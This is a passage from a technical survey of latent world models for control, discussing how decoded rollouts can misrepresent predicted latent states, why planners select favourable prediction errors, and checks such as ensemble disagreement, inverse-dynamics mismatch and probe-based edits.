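f(x* + u) ≈ x* + J·u,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at x*. The experiments showed that f contracts differences around training images, so J·u tends to be smaller than u. If J shrinks a difference to a fifth of its size, one pass leaves 20 per cent of it and two passes leave 4 per cent. Repeated passes therefore end at the training image, which mathematicians call an attractor. In an extreme case, the network mapped arbitrary images to a training image in a single pass.

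*Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019) extended this to networks trained on 2,000 handwritten digits or 1,000 small photographs. Applying a network repeatedly to corrupted images turned them into individual training images. Some networks also had spurious attractors, images outside the training set that other images turned into.

A world model's decoder usually runs only once, so it would show the full effect only in the extreme case. It also trains on many more images than these networks did, and the nearest training image may be nearly correct. The risk is greater for features that vary little in the data. A robot dataset can contain a million frames from only a few rooms, and a decoder trained on it could place the arm accurately but draw one of those rooms around it. Similarly, a decoder trained on a few mazes could draw a familiar maze in place of a new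 one.

An encoder can produce latents the decoder never trained on when an image shows a new kind of object. *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* (2023) trained a VAE, whose latents lie on the surface of a sphere, on images of the digits 0 and 1. When the VAE then encoded images of the digit 9, the latents gathered in a hole between the regions for 0 and 1. The decoder had no training there, although the latents came from real images and lay within the sphere's limits.

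### Blurred and missing objects

Blur can have several causes, only some of which involve unfamiliar latents. A decoder trained with squared error blurs any detail the latent doesn't determine. The predictor can add blur by averaging the latents of possible outcomes, as in the earlier example of a ball that falls to one side of a wedge. A linear decoder would draw the midpoint of the two latents as two half-transparent balls, one on each side, even though it draws each real outcome sharply. A nonlinear decoder might instead draw one ball in the middle, or something else entirely.

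Information can also be missing before the predictor runs. Byrd and colleagues trained three JEPA-style models to control a thin two-jointed arm in scenes with coloured rectangles moving along the edges of the image. Their own model, CF-JEPA, splits its 192-number latent into 128 numbers that depend on the agent's actions and 64 that don't. They then froze each encoder and trained a decoder to reconstruct its input images.

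The decoder drew the arm well from the action-dependent part and as a blur from the other. For the two rival models, LeWM and SMWM, the arm disappeared. The predictor played no part in these pictures, so prediction error cannot explain the loss. A measure of how widely the latents spread points to the encoders. This measure, the participation ratio, is

(Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²,

where the λ_i are the variances of the latents along their principal directions. It equals 1 if all the latents lie on a line and 192 if they spread equally in every direction. It was 12.9 for CF-JEPA, 2.24 for LeWM and 1.0 for SMWM. A line has only one coordinate, which is too few for an arm with two joints. The rivals also reached their goals in only 7 and 10 per cent of trials, compared with 48 per cent for CF-JEPA.

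The encoders were trained on scenes with rectangles, but Byrd and colleagues decoded scenes without them, so the test images differed slightly from the training images. The low success rates came from scenes with rectangles, so this mismatch alone is unlikely to have removed the arm.

LeWAM, the model in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, produces Push-T pictures that place the block consistently but blur its rotation. The blur appears in pictures decoded from encoded context frames as well as from imagined ones, so it does not come from the rollout. The paper's linear probes recovered the agent's and block's state with an R² of 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

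The misplaced distractor box in the lifting task is puzzling, because the probes recovered nothing about the boxes (R² of 0.00). The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the decoder made the box up. If it did, averaging might explain some of the error, since a decoder trained on squared error draws the average of the possible images when the latent doesn't distinguish between them. In Push-T, one distractor is a dot that travels along a long curve. If the dot covers a given pixel in 1 per cent of the images, averaging changes that pixel by only 1 per cent of the dot's contrast. The boxes in the lifting task are large and wobble. If a box covers some pixels in most of the images, the average contains a visible box there, even if the latent has no information about it.

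This explanation is incomplete. Averaging would put the same faint box in every picture, but in some pictures the boxes are missing. The decoder may have linked box positions to arm positions in particular recordings, since the task has only 200 demonstrations. A linear probe can also miss information that a nonlinear decoder can use. The probe's predictions for the boxes correlated weakly with their true positions (0.16, compared with 0.06 for the Push-T distractors). The paper doesn't name the decoder's loss, and the averaging argument would change with a different loss.

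### How the type of decoder changes the picture

If a pixel is black in half of the images that share a latent and white in the other half, a squared-error decoder draws it grey, with an expected squared error of 0.25. Grey is never correct, but it shows that the latent doesn't determine the pixel's colour.

Some decoders are also trained with an adversarial loss, which comes from a second network that learns to tell decoded images from real ones. If a latent leaves a pixel equally likely to be black or white, squared error alone favours grey, but the second network can detect the grey because real images never have it there. Drawing black or white avoids detection, though it is wrong half the time and raises the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.5. A perceptual loss, which compares images by features from a trained vision network, also tends to penalise blur. Both losses make pictures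 sharper, which removes a sign that the latent was ambiguous. Like squared error, they apply only to the latents in training. The decoder may have learned to produce realistic texture in general, but it was never trained to match that texture to an off-distribution latent.

Another approach is to restrict the latents. Each variable in the random part of Dreamer's state takes its value from a fixed list, so a sampled value is always one the decoder can receive in training. If every value occurs in the data, all the weights that read these values get trained, unlike w2 in the example. But most combinations of values never appear in training, because 32 variables with 32 options each give 32³², or about 10⁴⁸, combinations, and a million training frames can cover at most a million of them. The decoder can still draw a new combination well if the variables describe separate things, such as the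 positions of two objects. A combination that mixes two incompatible futures has no correct picture. The recurrent part of the state is continuous, so the lists do not constrain it.

A normalisation layer at the predictor's output is a milder restriction. It keeps imagined latents at the same scale as encoded ones and so prevents the growth in length that probably occurred in the long rollouts of de Freitas and colleagues. It does not control the direction of the latents, and the sphere in the digit experiment shows that a space of fixed-length latents can still have holes.

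Diffusion decoders instead start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the latent. During training, the decoder learns to recover images at noise levels ranging up to almost pure noise. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* and *D2C* both point out that this removes the hole problem by construction, because the noisiest training inputs have the same distribution as the noise that generation starts from. That guarantee does not extend to the latent, which comes from the encoder in training but from the predictor in a rollout.

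In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained such a decoder, with about 800 million parameters, to visualise a family of robot world models. They trained it only on latents from a frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, and never on predicted ones. The latents come at five per second and the decoded video runs at 20 frames per second, so the decoder must generate three frames between each pair of encoded ones. In a training clip of 33 frames, 24 have no latent. The researchers intended this, and they expect little motion within a fifth of a second. Even so, most of the frames in a decoded video show movement that the decoder supplied. The frames that have latents are therefore better evidence of when the gripper touched an object.

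The decoder normally samples in only two steps. Zholus and colleagues attribute the success of such a short process to the latents, which determine most of a picture's appearance. Using so few steps also makes the decoder resemble a regression network. The input to the first step is pure noise, and the loss is a squared error on the clean video (in compressed form), so the best first guess is the average of the videos that fit the latents. Only one step remains to turn that average into a specific video. This may be why the smaller models' rollouts still look blurry in places where a gripper touches an object, even though the decoder is generative.

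All the world models, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, share this decoder. If the larger models' rollouts show cleaner contact and folding, the difference must come mostly from the latents, since only the random noise could also vary. The comparison shows that the latents improve with size, but not that any particular detail in a picture is in the latent. Part of the improvement could also come from latents that are closer to the encoded set and therefore easier to decode.

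Two features of the training affect how the decoder is likely to treat unfamiliar latents. Zholus and colleagues replaced the latents with zeros in a tenth of the training samples, a standard technique that lets users strengthen the latents' influence later. The decoder therefore also learned to produce plausible robot video with no information about the scene. If it treats an unfamiliar latent as uninformative, the picture could look realistic but have little to do with what the predictor computed. The decoder was also trained only at 240 × 320, while some of the published rollouts use latents from 480 × 640 images. In those rollouts, even a perfectly predicted latent grid would be four times as large as any in the decoder's training.

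## Can a clean-looking rollout hide a wrong latent state?

The look of a decoded rollout depends on the decoder as well as the latent state. People usually judge the prediction by how the rollout looks, so they can mistake a poor prediction for a sound one when the frames are sharp and show every object, or a sound prediction for a poor one when the frames are blurred.

The possible cases depend on whether the latent lies in the encoded set, whether it represents the true state, and whether the picture is clean. A picture is clean if it could pass for a good reconstruction of a camera image, whatever it shows. A latent outside the encoded set counts as representing the true state if the predictor, the reward head and the policy respond to it as they would to the correct encoded latent. This can be true for one of these parts but not another.

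| Latent | State it represents | Picture | What a viewer would conclude | Is the viewer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the encoded set | True | Clean | The prediction is good | Yes |
| In the encoded set | True | Degraded | The prediction is bad | No |
| In the encoded set | Wrong | Clean | The prediction is good | No |
| In the encoded set | Wrong | Degraded | The prediction is bad | Yes |
| Outside it | True | Clean | The prediction is good | Partly, as some parts of the model may respond wrongly to the latent |
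| Outside it | True | Degraded | The prediction is bad | No |
| Outside it | Wrong | Clean | The prediction is good | No |
| Outside it | Wrong | Degraded | The prediction is bad | Yes |

Clean pictures of wrong latents are the most dangerous, because nothing in them prompts a check. Several experiments show such pictures, although it is often unclear whether the latents were inside the set that the encoder produces. There is also direct evidence that latents that work well for control can decode to degraded pictures. The claim that an off-distribution latent can produce a clean picture rests mainly on argument, because the closest experiment did not measure how far its latents lay from the encoder's set.

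### Wrong latents that look familiar

In the Push-T example, a decoder would probably draw a sharp image of the block turned by 20 degrees, and only a recording of what really happened would show that the real block had turned by 40 degrees.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied errors of this kind in recurrent state-space models, the design that PlaNet and Dreamer use. They trained the models on 64 × 64 images from four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah run, a hopper hop and a walker run. For each task, they did five training runs with different random seeds, each lasting a million simulator steps. The models behaved similarly whether the random part of the state was 30 continuous numbers or the 32 discrete variables described earlier.

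They mainly asked whether a common warning signal, disagreement within an ensemble, works for imagined latents. Their ensemble had five networks, each predicting the next latent from the current latent and the action. Such networks tend to agree where training data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce, so researchers often treat disagreement as a sign that a prediction is unreliable.

For each trained model, the team picked ten starting states where the networks agreed most and ten where they disagreed most. From each state they ran ten 50-step rollouts in which the policy chose its actions from the imagined latents. For comparison, they ran rollouts in which the encoder updated the latent with a real image before each prediction, so prediction errors could not build up from step to step.

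To measure error in physical terms, they trained a second decoder, alongside the image decoder, to read body positions from the latent. Adding it barely affected the agents' performance. They then replayed each rollout's actions in the simulator and took the average absolute difference between the decoded and simulated positions.

In the free-running rollouts, position error accumulated from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but disagreement stayed low from the familiar ones. From the unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high and quickly fell to the same low level while the position error was still growing. The comparison rollouts stayed accurate from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar ones their initial error shrank as new images corrected the latent.

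The signal fails because it concerns only the next step. All five networks have learned from many blocks at 20 degrees, so if the latent shows the block at that angle, they will agree on what a push does to it, whether or not the angle is correct.

Berger and colleagues attribute the fall in disagreement to an attractor effect, in which rollouts drift towards regions of latent space that the training data cover well. As evidence, they took the best training run for each task, projected its latents onto the two directions in which they vary most, and plotted arrows showing the typical one-step movement at each place. A rollout from an unfamiliar start soon joined the main stream of arrows. On a similar running task, a comparison model that predicts joint positions directly, without images or latents, became unstable from an unfamiliar start.

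They caution that this analysis is qualitative and that the attraction is an observation rather than a definitive finding. There are two other reasons for caution. The plots for the continuous version reduce 230 numbers to two, so a latent could appear to be in the main stream while lying far from the encoded set in another direction. The team also chose the unfamiliar starts for their extreme disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even without an attractor. Neither point affects the finding that disagreement did not track the error, which also held for the familiar starts.

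Berger and colleagues also subtracted the simulated reward from the predicted reward at each step, across 5,000 rollouts. The free-running rollouts consistently overestimated the reward, and the comparison rollouts did not. The team suggests that the well-covered regions coincide with successful behaviour. If so, a cheetah that stumbles in the simulator might recover its stride in the imagined rollout, because most of the training data show it running. Dreamer trains its policy on such rollouts, so the policy could learn actions that earn less reward than predicted.

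The team also decoded rollouts into images. The comparison rollouts stayed close to the simulator, while the free-running ones drifted further from it over time, whatever the start. The decoded images largely agreed with the decoded body positions. This agreement suggests that the latents themselves encoded the wrong pose, because the two decoders have separate weights and would probably have made unrelated errors on latents in untrained directions, as the picture and the reward did in the two-weight example. The evidence is thin, though, because the comparison is by eye and covers only the first rollouts in the team's collection, and both decoders learned from the same latents, so they could share some errors.

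In a robot task, running the planned actions provides a check that needs no decoder. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners that rate an action sequence mainly by how close its last imagined latent is to the goal latent. In one task from Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the arm has to open a door. The decoded prediction for the chosen actions showed the door open, but the door in the simulator stayed half open.

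Jia and colleagues computed the planner's cost across the Metaworld tasks in two ways, from the encoding of the frame the simulator reached and from the model's prediction of that frame. They measured how well each version separated successes from failures with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC was 0.94 for the real frames and 0.54 for the predictions, where 0.5 is chance. The encoder therefore distinguishes success from failure well, but the predicted latents lost almost all of that distinction. In the door example, the decoder probably drew what the planner was acting on.

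The planner's cost also hints at where such latents lie. The goal latent is an encoding of a real picture, so an imagined latent very close to it is also close to an encoded latent. The door's predicted cost was lower than the cost of a solution known to work, which is consistent with its imagined latent lying near the encoded set. But without knowing the distance itself, the latent could still have been some way off that set.

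Navigation tasks produce similar errors. In TwoRooms, the predictor behind *LePlanner* is very accurate over short distances but sometimes carries the agent through a wall, because a smooth function approximates an abrupt barrier poorly. The decoder for this task is nearly exact on real frames, and the data often shows an agent in the next room, so the decoded frame could look normal after such an error. *MEND* shows a maze rollout that matches reality at first, but by step 17 the decoded agent is in a part of the maze that the real agent never visits.

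It is harder to say whether the latent in the maze example was familiar. *MEND* describes such predictions as statistically ordinary, but it also describes the state deep in the rollout as far off the manifold of valid states. Its detector, trained only on real transitions, scores how far a prediction lies from the states reachable from the current one. The detector separated the larger-error half of single-step predictions from the smaller-error half with an AUROC of 0.80 in one environment and 0.69 in the maze.

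They also used the detector's output to nudge predictions back towards valid states, which reduced the single-step error by 6.4 per cent in the first environment and 3.0 per cent in the maze. They attribute the modest size of these gains to errors that replace the true state with another valid one. A detector that looks only for invalid states cannot catch these errors.

### Errors that a single frame cannot show

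A latent can also be wrong while its picture is correct. Suppose a cart moves at 1 metre per second and the latent has the right position but a speed of 1.2 metres per second. The picture of that moment matches the real one. After one control step of 0.02 seconds, the predicted cart is 4 millimetres too far along, which is invisible at low resolution, but after 30 steps it is 12 centimetres off.

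Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found that the models' latents captured velocity less accurately than position. They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 (a planning agent that learns its latents without reconstructing images) and LeWM on three simple simulated tasks: a pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a two-jointed arm. They trained each model four times for each kind of input and then froze it. They then trained a small network to predict each physical quantity from the latents, and compared its error with that of the same kind of network trained on shuffled answers. For positions, the error was 0 to 7 per cent of this baseline in most conditions. For velocities it was 3 to 22 per cent, and models trained on images did much worse than models given the simulator's state directly.

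On the cart task, rollouts from all three image-trained models diverged from the real trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Viewers can infer speed by comparing successive frames, but by the time an error in speed is visible, the position is wrong too.

Such errors can occur even when the state can be read accurately from the encoded latents. In a controlled test on the same cart task, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with the true simulator as the model and added noise to its steps. The state remained perfectly readable from the encoded latents, but the reward fell as the rollouts became less accurate. Similarly, a good score for reconstructing real images does not show whether the predictor is accurate.

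### Clean pictures of unfamiliar latents

A decoder can render an off-distribution latent as a clean image if its output happens not to depend on the direction in which the latent has drifted, as with the two-weight decoder when w2 = 0. A decoder can also learn to render such latents cleanly, which makes its images harder to interpret.

*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added a second level of planning to LeWM. It froze the original model and trained a new predictor that moves several steps ahead in a single jump, using a 32-number summary of the actions in between. A search chooses the summaries, and the first predicted latent becomes a subgoal for the original planner. On Push-T, with the goal 50 steps away, the original planner succeeded in 52.7 per cent of trials and the two-level version in 38.7 per cent.

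To check whether the latents still held visual information, the team trained a decoder on the frozen model. If z is the encoded latent of a future picture o and ẑ is the predicted latent for the same moment, the decoder D first learned to minimise

‖D(z) − o‖²,

and then to minimise

‖D(z) − o‖² + 0.5·‖D(ẑ) − o‖².

On held-out data, pictures from encoded latents had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 36.9 decibels, and pictures from predicted latents had 33.1. These correspond to typical pixel errors of about 1.4 and 2.2 per cent of the brightness range, and to a mean squared error 2.4 times as large for the predicted latents. SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures, was 0.991 for encoded latents and 0.983 for predicted ones.

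Caselli and colleagues infer that the control failures are more likely to come from the high-level planning, or from the timing or selection of subgoals, than from latents that lack useful information. The scores are evidence that the latents hold useful information. If the predicted latents had lost the block's position, no decoder could have drawn it correctly so often on held-out data.

The scores do not show that the original planner can use the predicted latents, however, because the decoder learned to correct the predictor's errors and the planner did not. Suppose again that the encoder maps a block at position s to (s, 0), and that the predictor always returns (s + 0.3, 0.5) for it. The decoder

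D(z) = z1 − 0.6·z2

draws both latents perfectly, since s + 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = s. The low-level planner looks for the reachable latent (t, 0) that is closest to the subgoal. The squared distance is

(t − s − 0.3)² + 0.25,

which is smallest at t = s + 0.3. The planner therefore moves the block to a position 0.3 away from the one in the picture. A decoder trained only on encoded latents, with a second weight near zero, would have drawn the block at s + 0.3, where the planner will actually put it. Training on predicted latents has made the picture more faithful to the world and less faithful to the latent.

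In another experiment in the paper, which bears more directly on the inference, the team gave the low-level planner encoded latents of real future pictures as subgoals. Success rose to 73.3 per cent, so the planner can reach good subgoals. But the new subgoals were both better chosen and produced by the encoder instead of the predictor. The improvement could therefore come from the better choice of subgoals, or from the planner responding badly to the predictor's outputs. Using latents predicted from the recorded actions as subgoals could help separate the two explanations.

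A test that kept the predictor and changed only the search gives the team's view better support. Restricting the search to action summaries close to recorded ones raised success from 38.7 to 48.7 per cent. The decoder's scores cannot show this effect because they cover only latents predicted from recorded actions, while the search produced latents from other actions.

Average image scores are also insensitive to small objects. Suppose the agent covers 0.3 per cent of the picture and differs from the background by half the brightness range. Drawing it in a completely wrong place changes 0.6 per cent of the pixels by 0.5, for a mean squared error of 0.0015. The two signal-to-noise ratios imply a difference in squared error of only about 0.0003, which would also arise if one predicted picture in five had the agent in the wrong place and the other four were as good as those from encoded latents.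 The agent is in the right place in the paper's example pictures, so there is no sign that this happened, but the averages cannot rule it out.

*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* shows that a decoder's training can change how wrong a picture looks at a given latent error. It scales latent distances so that two unrelated states are at distance 1. At distance 0.3 from the true latent, the decoded error was 0.38 for a model whose decoder was trained on encoded latents and 0.28 for one whose decoder was trained on rollouts. At distance 0.4, the errors were 0.52 and 0.47. These distances are measured from the true latent, so they do not show how far the latents had strayed from the set of encoded latents.

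Caselli and colleagues do not report that distance either, nor a substitute such as the round-trip residual, the change in a latent after decoding it and encoding the picture again. Their decoder can produce clean pictures from predicted latents after training on them. It is still an inference that a decoder trained only on encoded latents would produce a clean picture from an off-distribution one. The inference is reasonable because a decoder may respond only weakly to unused directions in latent space, but that depends on the network.

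### Poor pictures of latents that work

The opposite mistake is to reject a useful latent because its picture is poor. MuZero, a game-playing program, learns a latent model of a game and searches through it for good moves, without needing a decoder. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions with a decoder on small-board Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. They trained the decoder on encoded latents and on rollouts of up to five steps, and used its errors to train the rest of the model too.

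In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the decoder failed to draw the ball even from encoded latents. In Ms. Pacman it drew the moving characters unclearly, and in Pong the ball was blurred. Errors grew with rollout length, and after 20 steps even the stones on the Go board became blurry.

The program still played well. Its average score in Breakout was 359, compared with 383 for a version without a decoder. In Pong the scores were 19.7 and 20.1, out of a maximum of 21, and in Ms. Pacman the version with the decoder scored higher, 4,529 against 3,733. Scoring in the hundreds in Breakout requires repeatedly returning the ball, so the latents must contain some information about where the ball is or where the paddle should go. The decoder probably leaves the ball out because it covers so few pixels that omitting it adds little to the training error.

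The blur in the long rollouts is weaker evidence. In the Atari games, MuZero ran 18 simulations before each move. Each simulation adds at most one new state to the search, so no line of play could be longer than 18 steps, and most would be much shorter. A picture from step 20 shows a latent that the search never reaches. MuZero also starts a new search from a fresh image after every move, which removes the errors of the previous rollout. Its success is evidence for the latents near the start of a rollout but doesn't test the later ones.

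The robot model in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* is a similar but less clear case. Its decoded rollouts of the lifting task omit or misplace the distractor boxes, yet planning with the model succeeded in 97.6 per cent of trials. This success is limited evidence about the imagined latents because a controller can ignore the boxes and still do the task. The policy also succeeded in 94.0 per cent of trials without any planning, so most of the success does not depend on imagined latents.

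The planner's search method made a much larger difference. The 97.6 per cent came from a planner that varies the random noise from which the policy generates its actions, so it considers only actions that the policy was trained to produce. When the planner searched over raw actions instead, every model compared averaged only 3 to 8 per cent success over six tasks. Both planners used the same decoder and world model, so the look of the rollouts could not have predicted which planner would work.

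High rewards don't prove that a model's imagined latents are accurate either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared imagined latents with the encoded latents for the same moments and measured how much of the variation in the encoded latents the imagined ones explained. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even though this share was very low after just a few steps. This may be because a trained policy can act on the current encoded latent without needing an accurate rollout when it runs. The test episodes also used random actions to cover many situations, so the models may predict better in the states that their own policies visit. LeWM has no trained policy and relies entirely on planning with its rollouts. On these tasks, its predictions from images were too inaccurate for it to earn a high reward.

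## What do the pictures show when latents are optimised or edited?

A planner compares many action sequences and executes the one with the best imagined outcome, so it tends to pick sequences whose predicted outcomes are too good. Rollouts that follow recorded actions involve no such selection. Editing a latent by hand can cause a related problem, because an edit can also produce a vector that the encoder never would.

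### How a search selects favourable errors

Jia and colleagues write a planner's cost for an action sequence a as

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a),

where c_real(a) is the cost of the outcome the actions really lead to and ε(a) is the prediction error's contribution. A low c can come from a good outcome or from a strongly negative ε.

Suppose a planner compares 9,000 plans that all have a real cost of 1, and the errors in its predicted costs are independent with a standard deviation σ of 0.2. Jia and colleagues estimate that the lowest predicted cost among N such plans is below the real cost by about σ√(2 ln N), or 0.85 here, so the chosen plan has a predicted cost of about 0.15. Quadrupling the number of plans would lower the predicted cost to about 0.08 and leave the real cost at 1. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse.

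The estimate is only a guide, because real planners adapt their candidates as they search. The usual method, the cross-entropy method (CEM), samples action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around them and repeats. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that a search that minimises the distance to the goal latent need not keep either the actions or the imagined latents close to the training data.

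Some plans also fail because the planner never tries a good one. To separate these failures from those caused by errors in the predicted cost, Jia and colleagues computed the planner's cost for known solutions to the tasks. In 17 of 20 failures on Push-T, the known solution had a lower cost than all 900 candidates they had recorded from the search. In one of these failures, its cost was 0.091, compared with 0.33 for the best candidate. On the Metaworld robot-arm tasks, the known solution never had a lower cost than the planner's candidates, so the failures there came from the predicted cost.

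The two kinds of failure should look different when decoded. If the planner has missed a good plan, the imagined final state is still some distance from the goal, and the picture may show the block short of its target. If the cost function is at fault, the picture can show success even though the task failed, as it did for the door that stayed half open.

Jia and colleagues also tested a planner that makes no predictions. It finds the 30 recorded action sequences whose start and end best match the robot's current and goal positions, and executes their average. It solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, while using the world model to choose among the recorded sequences solved at most 87.

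### Plans that reach the goal only in the model

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, compare planning to the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised until a classifier confidently gives a wrong answer. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't when executed.

Tian and colleagues used published versions of two world models. DINO-WM, which predicts features from the DINOv2 vision model, was used to steer an agent through a door in the Wall task. LeWM was used to do the same in TwoRoom and to move a cube with a robot arm in Cube. Each plan had five blocks of five actions, and the models predicted one latent per block. The cross-entropy method (CEM) sampled 300 plans in each of 30 iterations. Researchers normally execute only the final plan, but they executed the plan from every iteration, starting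 from the same state each time.

Longer searches lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200, but the plans got worse. On Wall, success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 iterations, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The final plan failed on 52 per cent of the Wall problems that CEM had solved at some iteration, compared with 16 per cent on Cube and 7 per cent on TwoRoom.

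The team then tried to tell the failing plans from the successful ones without executing them. The predicted cost did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the last imagined latent to its nearest neighbour in the training data did no better (0.47 and 0.46). All but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, and 95 per cent of those on Cube, ended in an imagined latent as close to the training data as a real frame is.

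This is better evidence than the door example that a planner can end on a latent that is wrong but close to the encoded ones. A decoder trained on encoded latents would probably render that latent cleanly. The measurement covers only the last latent, so earlier ones could still have been far from the encoded ones.

Most of the problem on Wall came from a fault in the data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the recorded frames but only one in the stored positions, which DINO-WM also learns to predict. The model learned both rates, and its validation loss was normal, but the planner exploited the mismatch by choosing oversized actions. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82 per cent and the share of lost problems fell to 5 per cent.

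Limiting actions to the range in the training data also cut the share of lost problems on Wall from 52 to 37 per cent. It did not reduce the share on Cube, because the planner there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

These failures are common but not universal. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and six lost at most 8 per cent. Jia and colleagues reached a different diagnosis on Wall, where a scripted route through the door had a lower predicted cost than the planner's best candidate in 19 of 25 failures. The findings are compatible, because a bad plan can have a lower predicted cost than the working plan the planner abandoned but a higher one than a solution it never tried.

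### Reading the actions back

*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) proposes checking predictions with an inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers the action between two consecutive latents. If the inferred action is very different from the one the predictor received, the predicted transition does not fit its input.

Tian and colleagues adapted this check to models that predict one latent per block of actions. Two latents do not determine every action in a block, because an agent that takes five steps of 1 unit ends in the same place as one that takes a single step of 5 units and then waits. In TwoRoom, a network trained to recover the individual actions from the two latents did no better than guessing their average, but one trained to predict the sum of the actions was accurate (R² of 0.96).

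They therefore trained a small network g on consecutive encoded latents to predict the sum s(a_t) of each block. For a plan with H blocks, the mismatch is

r(a) = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s(a_t)‖²,

and the planner minimises the predicted cost plus λ·r(a). The weight λ adjusts at each iteration to keep the two terms on a comparable scale.

Suppose a bad plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a good one 0.4. The bad plan's actions add up to 12 units per block, but g estimates only 6 from the imagined latents, so its mismatch is (12 − 6)² = 36. If the good plan's mismatch is 1 and λ is 0.02, adding λ times the mismatch to each cost gives totals of 0.82 and 0.42, and the planner now chooses the good plan.

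The table gives CEM's success rates in per cent. In the last two columns, the agent replans during the episode.

| Task | Best iteration | Final plan | Final plan with check | Replanning | Replanning with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56 | 39 | 76 | 88 | 89 |
| Cube | 68 | 64 | 79 | 70 | 81 |
| TwoRoom | 80 | 77 | 81 | 85 | 87 |

The largest gain came with another planner, MPPI, which also samples action sequences and weights them by predicted cost. The check raised MPPI's success on Wall from 56 to 94 per cent with a third world model, JEPA-WM. Planners that rarely lost solved problems gained nothing significant from the check, and some did worse with it. JEPA-WM's success on Push-T, for example, fell from 67 to 52 per cent. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a planner loses solved problems before adding the check.

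The network g has the same weakness as a decoder, since it is trained on encoded latents and then applied to imagined ones. Once the mismatch is part of the cost, the planner also optimises against g. On Wall, the final plan still failed on 10 per cent of the problems that an earlier iteration had solved. The check changes which candidates the planner prefers, but the team did not establish how large a mismatch should lead a person to reject a single plan.

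One of their figures shows decoded predicted states for CEM's final plan and for a plan found with the check. Each row of pictures has the plan's mismatch beside it, with circles that compare the planned and recovered sums. The numbers and circles, not the pictures, show that CEM's plan does not fit its own prediction. Another figure uses the nearest training frame as the picture of each predicted ending. This is reasonable for latents so close to the training data, but a real frame always looks clean, so it cannot reveal anything unusual about the latent.

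### Moving a latent along a probe direction

Editing lets researchers test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) ran this test on OthelloGPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe gave a direction for each state of a square. The researchers added the direction for "mine" to the network's internal vectors to flip a piece, then checked whether the predicted moves fit the altered board.

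*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) compared the results of such edits with the correct output from a simulator. In the paper's Rayworld, two discs move at constant velocity, and an observer sees them as a strip of 128 pixels. A transformer learned to predict the next strip from the earlier ones. A linear probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities from the transformer's internal vectors with an R² of 0.87.

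To move a disc, they made the smallest change that would bring the probe's reading to the new state s*. For a probe f(z) = Wz + b, the edited vector is

z* = z + W⁺(s* − f(z)),

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. The probe then read the new state exactly, but the disc in the predicted strip did not move. Even with the edit's strength and layer tuned, the error against the correct strip fell by only 4 per cent.

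They also trained a network to map the simulator's state directly to an internal vector, and overwrote one layer with its output. This reduced the error by 66 per cent and put the disc roughly where it should be. But the transformer's later layers gradually build up a rough picture of the next strip, and the network succeeded by writing an approximation of that picture. The result therefore does not show that the model represents the discs' positions as a simulator does.

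Training the model to render each frame from a changing viewpoint made its internal state more like a simulator's. The model computed its state before it received the viewpoint, so the state had to work for every viewpoint. In a version with 8 rays, probe edits worked much better after this training.

A simpler example shows how a probe, a decoder and a predictor can respond differently to an edited latent. Suppose an encoder writes a cart's position s into both coordinates of the latent, so that z = (s, s). The probe and the decoder use the first coordinate, and the predictor uses the second. All three are exact on encoded latents. If a researcher changes the first coordinate from 0.2 to 0.8, the resulting latent (0.8, 0.2) is not the encoding of any picture. The decoder draws the cart at 0.8, but the predictor continues from 0.2, so the cart jumps back in the next frame. If the decoder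 used the second coordinate instead, the picture would not change, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the latent does not hold the position.

A decoded picture of the edited moment is therefore not enough to judge an edit. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit to start the intended rollout and to be distinguishable from no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target. *Reading the Room* (2026) removes one direction from a recurrent world model's state and compares the effect with that of removing each of 50 random directions. Ten steps later, the chosen direction's effect had weakened but was still more extreme than that of any random direction. In each of five separately trained models, however, its effect on next-step prediction error was no different from that of random directions.

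### Edits that work for the wrong reason

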